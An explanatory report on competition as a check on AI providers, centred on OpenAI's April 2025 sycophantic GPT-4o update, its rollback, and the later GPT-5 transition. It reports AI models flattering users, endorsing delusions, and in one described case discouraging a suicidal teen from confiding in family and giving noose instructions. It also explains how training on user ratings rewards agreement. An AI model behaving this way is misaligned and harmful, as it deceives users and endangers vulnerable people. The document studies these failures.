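# Competition among AI providers as a check on model misbehavior

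## What it takes for customers to discipline an AI provider

Market discipline is the pressure on a company to correct its conduct when it loses customers or fears losing them. AI providers are the companies that train and sell assistants, which are conversational programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Assistants sometimes misbehave, meaning they harm their users or other people, or depart from what the provider says they should do. An assistant may flatter someone into a bad decision, or claim to have finished work that it never did. Users who object can complain or switch to a rival. If the threat of losing customers reliably made providers fix their models, regulators and courts would have less to do.

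### How an assistant gets its manner

A language model is first trained to predict text from an enormous body of writing. It can then continue almost any passage, but it has no settled way of treating its user until post-training gives it one. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's post-training procedure. The company published it after withdrawing an update that had made its model GPT-4o flatter people. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.) The model first learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

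The rating is the reward signal, and in practice there are several. OpenAI lists whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer can supply that last signal. The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. In an invented example, a provider scores responses from 0 to 1 on accuracy and on user approval. A blunt, correct answer gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on approval, the blunt answer scores higher, 0.82 to 0.66. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.66. The provider has then rewarded flattery by giving more weight to what users like, even though nobody instructed the model to flatter.

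Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, has experienced staff try the model by hand, and then runs an A/B test. A small number of users get the new version, and the company looks at their ratings, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and how they use the product. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so users could find that the app behaved differently under the same name. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and a single default personality in the spring of 2025, so each change had a very large audience.

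Customers influence a model before any of them switch providers. Their ratings can enter the reward signal, and providers use their behavior in A/B tests to help decide whether to release a version. Both reflect what people like during a conversation or trial, so a harm that the user doesn't notice is either not recorded or recorded as approval.

### Exit and voice

The usual terms for how customers react when a firm or organization gets worse come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. For an AI provider, exit includes giving up AI products altogether, and voice includes complaining in public while remaining a customer. Hirschman thought other economists had neglected voice. Milton Friedman, for example, had argued for school vouchers because they would let parents express their views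 directly, by withdrawing their children. Hirschman replied that parents could express their views more directly by stating them.

Hirschman (2018), in *Exit and Voice*, a summary of the theory for a dictionary of economics, described exit as powerful but blunt, because it alerts management to a problem without identifying it. A fall in subscriptions at an AI company could come from a deceitful model, a price rise or a rival's better coding tool. Customers who complain can explain what is wrong, but complaining takes time and effort, everyone shares the benefit whether or not they complained, and management can ignore it. Complaints carry weight when customers might leave, because a company that ignores them then risks losing revenue to a decent rival. Hirschman made this point especially about important customers.

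Customers' threat to leave can lose force when the most critical of them carry it out. Hirschman's example was parents who move their children from public to private schools and who would otherwise have pressed hardest for reform of the public schools. An AI provider whose most critical users leave may likewise end up listening to those who like the model as it is.

Boycotts on behalf of other people have a further weakness. The working paper *Exit vs. Voice* concludes that in a competitive world, exit (divestment and boycotts) does less than voice (engagement) to make firms act responsibly. One reason is that a person's incentive to join a boycott may not match the interest of society. The paper's remedy does not fully transfer to chatbots, however, because it relies on well-diversified investors with a say in the company. ChatGPT users can rate a response with a thumbs-down button, but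 that does not give them a comparable say.

That button is still an unusual form of voice. Most firms must read a complaint and decide what to do about it, whereas an AI provider can use the click directly in training, whether it signals a complaint or praise.

### Six conditions

Hirschman, drawing on earlier work about vouchers, thought exit, or switching to a competitor, worked far better for food than for health care or schooling, since people buy food often and can compare it easily. AI assistants resemble both kinds of goods. People use them daily and can quickly try a rival, but they often consult an assistant because they cannot judge the answer themselves.

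Six conditions must hold for market discipline to correct a fault in a model. The list is a way to assess the cases and not an established result.

1. Users notice the fault. A restaurant's food poisoning shows the next day, while a supplement may do its damage over years, and few buyers will trace the illness to the bottle.
2. They mind it. Drivers mind brakes that fail, but people who buy sweet drinks know about the sugar and buy them for it.
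3. A rival lacks it. A passenger who resents baggage fees gains nothing by changing airlines if every airline on the route charges them.
4. Moving is cheap. Changing toothpaste costs nothing; changing banks means redirecting a salary and a dozen standing payments.
5. The provider feels the loss. A landlord with a waiting list loses little when an unhappy tenant moves out.
6. Removing the fault is the provider's best way to win users back. A gym that loses members over broken machines may find two free months cheaper than repairs.

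Customers can object strongly to a provider's practice and still stay because they do not know that it applies to them. Jennifer Zou of the firm Profound surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 and reported the results in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026). Almost all of the users were concerned about privacy, but whether they acted on that concern depended on what they knew about a provider's policy on training with their data, not on how worried they were.

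Customers also have patchy knowledge of rivals. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users and 41% of people who had heard of it but did not use it. Some of that gap must be selection, since people who tried Claude and distrusted it have presumably stopped using it. Even so, reputation seems a weak guide to which rival lacks a given fault.

Opening an account with a second provider takes a minute, but Zou points out that users have conversation history, saved preferences and uploaded files in the first. Hirschman originally tended to treat exit as effortless, but he later revised that view, as *Models of Man and Models of Policy* recounts, because searching for alternatives and breaking habits take effort. Many users avoid the choice by multihoming, or using several services at once; about 43% of Zou's respondents gave different tasks to different assistants.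 These users can exit partially. Someone who catches a model inventing legal citations may move legal questions elsewhere but keep the account for recipes, so the provider's count of active users will not change.

In a growing market, a provider can lose thousands of disgusted users entirely in a month and still finish the month with more users than it had at the start. The Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026) summarizes a study of worldwide mobile-app use from May 2023 to December 2025. The study found that every major model launch coincided with growth across the whole market, with little sign that one company gained at another's expense. The researchers expect this to change as growth slows.

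The last condition is that the provider responds to losing users by fixing the fault. It can instead cut prices, add features or release a more capable model, and any of these may bring people back without the fault being fixed. Sometimes the fault itself attracts users. If removing it would win back two million users but drive away three million who liked it, competition gives the provider a reason to leave it in.

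Customers discipline a provider only if they mind its model's misbehavior, and this requirement is hardest to meet when the harm falls on people who are not customers. Those victims have no subscription to cancel, so discipline depends on customers caring enough about strangers to give up a product that serves them well.

### Whose departure a provider feels

Who pays a provider determines which customers can hurt it. The table gives Zou's estimates for American users. A person's main assistant is the one that handles most of their tasks, and paid plans include those an employer or school provides.

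| Assistant (provider) | Main assistant for | Users on a paid plan | Paying users who pay for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 58% | 32% | 79% |
| Gemini (Google) | 25% | 18% | 66% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 7% | 34% | 67% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 4% | 28% | 28% |
| Grok (xAI) | 2% | 21% | 87% |

Worldwide, free users make up a much larger share than the American figures suggest. OpenAI told investors in November 2026 that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). When a free user leaves, OpenAI loses no subscription fee, but it does lose a possible future subscriber and, since early 2026, someone to show advertisements to.

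Advertising still brings in only about 2% of OpenAI's revenue. *OpenAIの広告事業、わずか200日で10億ドル規模に成長* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that it reached an annual rate of $1 billion about 200 days after launch, and *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) puts the company's total at about $50 billion a year. If advertising's share grows, free users will matter more to OpenAI, but chiefly through how often and how long they use the product. OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, but a company that sells its users' attention to advertisers still has less reason to worry about a fault that keeps people talking than about one that makes them close the app.

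A provider can more easily notice when subscribers leave, because they pay monthly and can cancel. Most ChatGPT subscribers pay with their own money. OpenAI also sells to businesses and charges software developers to use its models, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes part of the company's recent growth to demand for its enterprise products.

Anthropic depends much more heavily on businesses. Most of its revenue comes from companies that pay by the amount of text their software sends to and receives from Claude, and the rest includes consumer subscriptions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Reported revenue for those months was about $33 billion, so these customers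 spent an average of about $1.7 billion each. A customer that large has more influence than any individual user, and it can exert that influence without cancelling, by sending part of its traffic to a rival and seeing what happens.

Large customers may leave a provider for reasons other than model misbehavior. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* reported that Anthropic warned investors that customers might spend less, switch to cheaper models or adopt open-source ones, all of which are responses to price. A bank that buys Claude to write software will notice when the code fails but may never learn how the same model talks to a lonely teenager.

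Only 28% of Copilot's paying users buy their own plan. The rest have one from an employer or a school, so the person who uses the assistant is often not the one who chose it. An office worker whom Copilot misleads can complain to the IT department but can hardly move the company's contract to another provider. The Smith School study describes Gemini as earning minimal direct revenue and being supported by Google's wider business, which should limit the harm to Google from losing any one group of Gemini users.

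### What made the provider change course

When a provider withdraws a bad update, the public usually sees an apology and a changed model. The provider may have acted because users left and it wants them back, or because users and journalists complained loudly, even though hardly anyone left. A court or regulator may also have compelled the change, or come close to it. Market discipline caused the change only if customers left or the provider feared that they would.

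Complaints can also start a correction that a law completes. Public Books' *Listen Closely* recounts how Ralph Nader used testimony from lawsuits over a Chevrolet model to campaign against the car and its maker, which led to the American vehicle safety act of 1966. A company may also find a fault through its own testing and fix it with no customer involved.

Timing is the first thing to check when working out why a company reversed a change. Two days after release, few customers have had time to cancel, so complaints or the company's own monitoring are more likely causes. A reversal just after a regulator opens an inquiry suggests legal pressure, although companies often expect inquiries and act before they open.

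Usage data would be better evidence of whether customers forced a change. If they did, active users, renewals or spending should have dropped beforehand and perhaps recovered afterward. Providers don't publish most of these numbers, and each has data only on its own side of a switch. Outside estimates based on mobile app data miss business contracts, which account for much of the revenue.

Internal documents are the best evidence of why a provider made a decision. An email predicting cancellations would show that fear of losing customers drove the decision, even if none had left yet. But such documents tend to become public through litigation, so they are most plentiful in disputes that already involved a court. A reader who relied on them alone would overestimate the law's influence on providers.

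A provider's own explanation for correcting a model is easy to get but needs the most care, since a company facing lawsuits has a strong reason to call the correction voluntary. The explanation may also be too vague to help. OpenAI says it watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, before it rolled back GPT-4o. Customers leaving (exit) would appear in the usage and complaints (voice) in the feedback, but OpenAI does not say which prompted the rollback.

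Of the reasons a provider might fix a fault, fear of losing customers is the hardest to document, because customers don't leave if the fix comes quickly enough. Comparing similar faults helps. If a provider promptly fixes the ones its paying customers notice but not the ones they miss, fear of losing those customers is probably part of the reason.

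## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because it flattered people. OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, the Model Spec, tell its models not to be sycophantic, so this was misbehavior by the company's own standard. OpenAI later explained in some detail how it had trained, tested and approved the update, and its employees told reporters about the parts it had left out.

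### From release to rollback

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did little to announce it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that he also admitted the model still "glazes too much", slang for heaping on praise. In an exchange on April 25, another user wrote that GPT-4o had been "very yes-man like lately", and Altman agreed and promised a fix, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025).

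Over the weekend, people filled X and Reddit with screenshots. In one widely shared example, a user proposed selling "shit on a stick" as a gag gift, and ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. Another user claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster, and ChatGPT reassured them about the choice, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). In a more serious example from Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

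Screenshots like these are poor evidence of how the model usually behaved, because people share the most absurd replies and some wrote prompts to provoke them. But OpenAI, which could see far more than the screenshots, similarly concluded that the update had validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

On Sunday, April 27, Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying" and that fixes would arrive that day and during the week. Late that night, to reduce the damage quickly, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested instructions alone would not be enough, because sycophancy learned in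 training is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and cannot simply be switched off.

OpenAI started restoring an earlier version on Monday, and the rollback took about 24 hours. On Tuesday afternoon Altman announced that free users had the old version back and that paying users should get it later that day, Fortune reported.

OpenAI published its first explanation that same Tuesday, writing that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, found this "relatively thin". He preferred the longer explanation of May 2, in which OpenAI described the training changes and admitted that some testers had had misgivings. He compared it to the report engineers write after an outage.

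### How ratings turned into flattery

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company has not said what the primary signal measures or how much weight each signal had.

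Clicks of this kind favor agreement because people prefer responses that agree with them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of data that Anthropic had collected on which of two responses people prefer. Whether a response matched the user's views was among the best predictors of their choice. Even a weak preference can have a large effect, because training can amplify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. If responses that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than those that do not, training initially moves the model toward agreement, even when the user is wrong.

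To see how much a small bias can grow, suppose that people choose an agreeing response over a disagreeing one 60% of the time. Developers often convert such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one response over the other. Odds of 60 to 40 give the agreeing response a lead of ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

In a standard form of reinforcement learning, the trained model's odds of agreeing are its original odds multiplied by e^(k × lead), where k is how hard the training pushes toward high scores. If a model originally agreed half the time, training at k = 1 makes it agree 60% of the time, which is how often people preferred agreement. With the same preferences, training at k = 5 makes it agree 88% of the time.

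If a second signal scores the disagreeing response 0.41 higher because it is more accurate, the two leads cancel, and the model keeps agreeing half the time however strong the training is. If the developer then halves the weight of the accuracy signal, agreement regains a lead of about 0.2, and at k = 5 the model agrees 73% of the time. OpenAI's diagnosis follows this pattern, with user ratings favoring agreement while the signal that had offset such a tendency lost influence.

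Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreeing with the user from the reward. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making the model more sycophantic than it was before. Applying it would require the developer to recognize when a response endorses the user's belief, which is easier when the user makes a false claim about volcanoes than when the user shares a business plan.

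Memory and the system prompt were suspected causes along with ratings. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects.

OpenAI's two explanations also do not quite match in how they describe user ratings. In the first, the company described thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, but in the second it described the reward signal based on them as new in this update. Willison was surprised that the signal was new, since OpenAI had been collecting the clicks for a couple of years. Perhaps earlier updates had used them in some other way.

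### The staff who objected

The update's results on OpenAI's automated tests, which the company calls offline evaluations, generally looked good, and participants in the A/B test seemed to like it. But none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that research part of the release process. Its rival Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

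That comparison comes from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a November 2025 *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymously. They learned that engineers had made many candidates for the April update and A/B tested a handful. One version, which employees came to call HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

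HH still had to pass a hands-on trial by staff, which the company calls a vibe check. The Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, according to three employees, but OpenAI released HH anyway.

OpenAI's own account also says that the company released the update because of good metrics despite testers' unease, and it calls this the wrong decision. But it describes the testers' warning more mildly. OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, where some were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed flattery on Slack but never recorded it as a finding in the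 formal review. Even so, OpenAI's post doesn't mention that employees had identified this exact problem before release and created a Slack channel for it.

Georgetown Law puts the release in the context of a shrinking safety effort, citing departures of safety researchers and a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on testing. Those cuts may have mattered elsewhere, but in this case staff found the problem in the time they had, and the company gave more weight to the A/B test results. A test for sycophancy would have helped them more than another week of testing, because it would have given them a measurement to weigh against the other metrics.

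All the customer evidence OpenAI had before the release favored the flattering version, HH. Customers' clicks had helped train it, and OpenAI had selected it partly because of their choices and return visits in the A/B test. OpenAI competes for daily users, so it had a commercial reason to release HH, and the objection to doing so came from employees.

### Whether users left

The reversal came so quickly that users leaving is unlikely to have caused it. Altman admitted the problem the day OpenAI completed the release, and by Sunday the company had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. Some people may have closed their accounts that weekend, but no published report or figure shows that users moved to rivals.

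The limited public traffic data suggest the opposite. The web analytics firm Similarweb estimated that visits to ChatGPT's website rose 13% from March to April 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's user base expands while established web giants lose ground* (2025). None of the world's other ten biggest sites grew that month. May is more informative because the update was live only at the end of April. ChatGPT's visits rose another 6.8% in May, according to Voronoi's *ChatGPT vs X* (2025), which also used Similarweb data.

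Rivals had a mixed May, as figures in The Decoder's *ChatGPT continues to dominate the chatbot market with 5.49 billion visits* show.

| Service | Visits in May 2025 | Change from April |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.49 billion | +6.8% |
| Gemini | 527.7 million | +28.9% |
| DeepSeek | 436.2 million | −9.15% |
| Perplexity | 178.6 million | +12.1% |
| Grok | 178.6 million | −8.92% |
| Claude | 99.7 million | +4.2% |

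If users had left ChatGPT because they disliked its flattery, some should have gone to Grok. When a CNN (2025) reporter asked both chatbots after the rollback whether she was a god, Grok began its answer with "Nah", while ChatGPT said there were philosophical ways to explore the idea before saying that no evidence supported it. Yet Grok lost visits in May, and Claude grew more slowly than ChatGPT. Gemini is the rival most likely to have gained, and its app overtook ChatGPT's in downloads for the first time in April and May. But its growth has another explanation, since PYMNTS's *OpenAI Gaining Market Share in AI Tools, With Google a Far Second* connects the April rise to Google's new Gemini 2.5 model.

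These figures are too coarse to settle the matter. A monthly total can hide four days of lower use, especially in a growing market. Web traffic also misses use through other companies' software, and analytics firms revise their past numbers, as Liu, Huang and Wang (2025) warn in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, a World Bank study based on another firm's estimates. The data do rule out a large and lasting loss of traffic. Liu and colleagues put ChatGPT's share of visits to the 60 most popular generative AI sites at 77% in April 2025. According to Similarweb, most ChatGPT users did not use a rival in the first three months of that year, so they had no second assistant ready.

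It was also unclear which provider a user could have switched to for an assistant that didn't flatter them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested models from many providers and found that all of them gave users more supporting than opposing considerations.

OpenAI could still have acted because it feared that users would leave. Turley recalled thinking that Monday, as teams met in a war room, "We need to solve it frickin' quickly." He could have been worried about losing customers, about the headlines, or simply about a broken product. The company's own data weaken the case that it feared losing users, since the A/B test had found people more likely to return to HH than to the alternatives. If OpenAI had gone by expected daily use alone, it would have kept the update. A defender of market discipline can answer that an A/B test covers a short period and that people may tire of praise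 over months. OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction heavily in future gives that idea some support. But neither the company nor its employees have described a forecast of cancellations.

OpenAI restored the old version for free users before subscribers. This is further, though weak, evidence that cancellations were not its main worry, since a company worried mainly about cancellations would have had reason to restore subscribers first. But technical convenience may explain the order.

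By contrast, there is evidence of complaint throughout the episode. Altman first admitted the problem in reply to a complaint, and OpenAI ended its first explanation by thanking everyone who had spoken up. By then, several journalists who wanted to write about the story had already contacted Willison. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call the affair an embarrassing stumble for the company's reputation and attribute the outcry to OpenAI's "most vocal users". Legal pressure over harm to users became prominent later, when the parents of a teenager who had died sued in August. In Hirschman's terms, voice succeeded, and exit played at most a minor role. Public ridicule and the company's embarrassment at breaking its own rule are enough to explain a reversal within three days.

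### Why the same public rewarded and mocked the model

ChatGPT's users helped cause the fault through their ratings and then exposed it through their complaints. The two groups may have been different people, since the ratings came from a very large population and the complaints came from people who post about AI on X and Reddit. But one person could easily have done both, because ratings and complaints reflect different judgments.

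Flattery is much easier to detect across many conversations than within one. Users who rate a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are judging only that response, usually to their own question and often while pleased with the answer. If ChatGPT calls a user's essay brilliant, the user may believe it. When the same user sees posts on X in which ChatGPT calls a dozen worse ideas brilliant, they realize the praise was worthless. Users who posted screenshots side by side made this comparison, which OpenAI's A/B test had not.

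Ridicule is an unreliable way to detect misbehavior, though, because it needs a fault that is funny and easy to show in one image. Milder flattery had been drawing jokes for months. Goedecke wrote in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that he had earlier advised people to present their work to the model as someone else's to avoid its praise. OpenAI withdrew an update only when the April one made the flattery impossible to miss, which suggests that complaints limited how visibly sycophantic the model could be but did little about milder flattery.

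### What OpenAI changed in its release process

The company's main commitment in May 2025 was to treat a model's manner as a possible reason to stop a release. Until then its blocking safety tests had mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. From now on, it said, problems such as deception, unreliability, invented facts or a bad personality could block a launch even when the A/B results looked good and the evidence against the model was only the judgment of testers. It also promised to:

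- add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
- let volunteers try some models in an early "alpha" phase and comment on them directly;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

For users, it announced a choice of several default personalities and easier ways to give feedback during a conversation.

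These promises address the decision that went wrong more than the training that produced the flattering model. The essay *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* points out that OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. It recommends using such clicks only to assess models and giving the expert testers something close to a veto. It also quotes the technology executive Emmett Shear, who argued that a model trained on a mathematics score might cheat at mathematics, whereas one trained on users' reactions will learn to manipulate users. OpenAI says the ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Both can be right, since a thumbs-down may mean that the code does not run, which the company needs to know, or that the answer was unwelcome, in which case training on it teaches the model to flatter.

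Outsiders could not check how much of the program OpenAI carried out. Three months after the rollback, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

### The version that came back

OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced in its behavior. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that it was a version from late March, known inside the company as GG. (One newsletter, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, identified it as a model from November 2024, but the *Times* got its information from employees.) GG was one of the last couple of updates that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called sycophantic on April 27. OpenAI replaced the version that people were laughing at with GG, rather than with an older version, because the March update had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding.

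The people at greatest risk from that model were unlikely to switch providers or complain. In March, a month before the outcry, Altman and other executives had received many odd emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The people writing were enthusiastic and had no complaints, and OpenAI was not then searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Through that spring and summer, some people used ChatGPT for many hours every day, and a count of return visits would have made them look like its most satisfied customers.

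The *Times* found nearly 50 cases in which people had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. One of the dead was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began discussing suicide with the chatbot in March and took his life in April. ChatGPT at times suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from confiding in his family, and near the end it gave him instructions for tying a noose. His parents filed the August 2025 suit, and by late November OpenAI faced five suits over deaths.

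These cases do not show the effect of the April 25 update, since it was live for only a few days and Raine's conversations began before it. A count by reporters also cannot establish how often such crises happen, or how many would have happened anyway among hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations from after August and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure does not separate people whom the chatbot had made worse from those who were already ill.

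OpenAI already had evidence that heavy use and poor well-being go together. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may simply talk to ChatGPT more. But it does cast doubt on frequent return visits, which OpenAI had used to help select HH, as a sign that a model is good for its users.

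OpenAI made a larger correction in August 2025, when it replaced the default model with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the two models in the ChatGPT interface and found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o, though GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. Some users disliked its cooler manner and wanted GPT-4o back. By October, Turley had told staff that the safer version was not connecting with people and had set a target for more daily users.

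Sycophancy has persisted through several generations of models since then. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of long conversations, OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, failed 27.4% of the cases designed to detect flattery. An instruction to put accuracy first cut that to 3.1%, so a provider can reduce sycophancy without retraining the model. But the same instruction made Astra cold more often when a user deserved support, raising that failure rate from 0.9% to 15.5%.

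## The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, but GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August 7, 2025, when GPT-5 replaced it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called the new model "less effusively agreeable". Many users disliked the change, and the next day the company promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the model, explains how the company reduced the flattery. In the spring, OpenAI had rolled back an update and rewritten the system prompt. For GPT-5, it changed the post-training by scoring the model's responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal.

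The sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model on a fixed set of messages that could draw out flattery. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI does not say whether it used the same scoring method in training and in these tests. If it did, the results may overstate the improvement, because the model would have been trained to score well by that method.

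The company knew the change carried a commercial risk. At the launch, it wrote that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction, though it expected GPT-5's other improvements to keep users happy.

### The protest of August 2025

OpenAI gave no transition period. Willison (2025) recorded in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the older models disappeared from a person's ChatGPT account as soon as GPT-5 arrived, and old conversations reopened in the new model. One of OpenAI's aims was to remove a confusing menu of models, which had left many people on GPT-4o simply because it was the default. Software developers could still buy access to GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs use its models.

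Complaints soon filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose author accused OpenAI of a bait-and-switch and wrote, "I'm done". The user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, and that its warmth had "felt... human". Willison quotes another user who relied on the model for creative collaboration, role-play and emotional nuance, and did not need a model that was better at coding.

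People were protesting the loss of several things, not only flattery. Some had built work routines around a particular model. Others suspected that GPT-5's automatic switch, which sets how much effort goes into each question, was sending them to cheaper models. The switch also broke for part of the launch day, and Altman admitted in a post that Willison copied that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

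On August 8, Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". He promised to restore the model for Plus subscribers and to watch usage when deciding how long to keep it. By August 12, GPT-4o was back in the menu by default for all paying customers, on plans that VentureBeat listed at $20 to $200 a month, while free users had to stay with GPT-5. Altman pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

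Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, connected the return to customers leaving. OpenAI has not said how many cancelled. Its promise to restore GPT-4o came one day after the launch, which was hardly enough time to measure a loss of revenue, but the company could well have been responding to the threat of one. These subscribers had little to lose by cancelling, because OpenAI had already removed a main reason for them to stay.

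The restriction to paying customers fits that explanation. In April OpenAI had restored the older model for free users first, but in August it did not restore GPT-4o for them. Cost may also explain the difference, since running old models takes up expensive chips. Altman gave that reason for offering another old model, GPT-4.5, only on the $200 plan.

According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, Altman told reporters the following week that API revenue had roughly doubled in the 48 hours after GPT-5 came out, even as other customers protested. The newsletter called the protest the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history, but Altman said that "a very small percentage" of users had intense attachments to a model. He admitted that the company had "screwed some things up in the rollout".

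### What OpenAI's leaders told staff

In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned this from four employees with access to the company's Slack. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

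In his message, Turley treated users' lukewarm response to the safer model as a competitive problem. Companies seldom put their fear of losing customers in writing so clearly. However, the message does not show that he asked anyone to make the model more flattering, and a 5% rise could have come from faster answers or better images.

GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o by outside measures as well as OpenAI's own. That same month, the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. It also gave advice suited to the particular condition instead of only pointing to a crisis line. It still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

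By December OpenAI had raised its alarm to "code red", which Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality* describes as the highest level on a scale of yellow, orange and red. The immediate cause was competition from Google. Google's image generator, Nano Banana, had become a hit in August, and its Gemini app had briefly displaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store. In November its Gemini 3 model passed OpenAI's on LM Arena, a public leaderboard. Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier, as Goldman (2025) recalled in *Fortune*.

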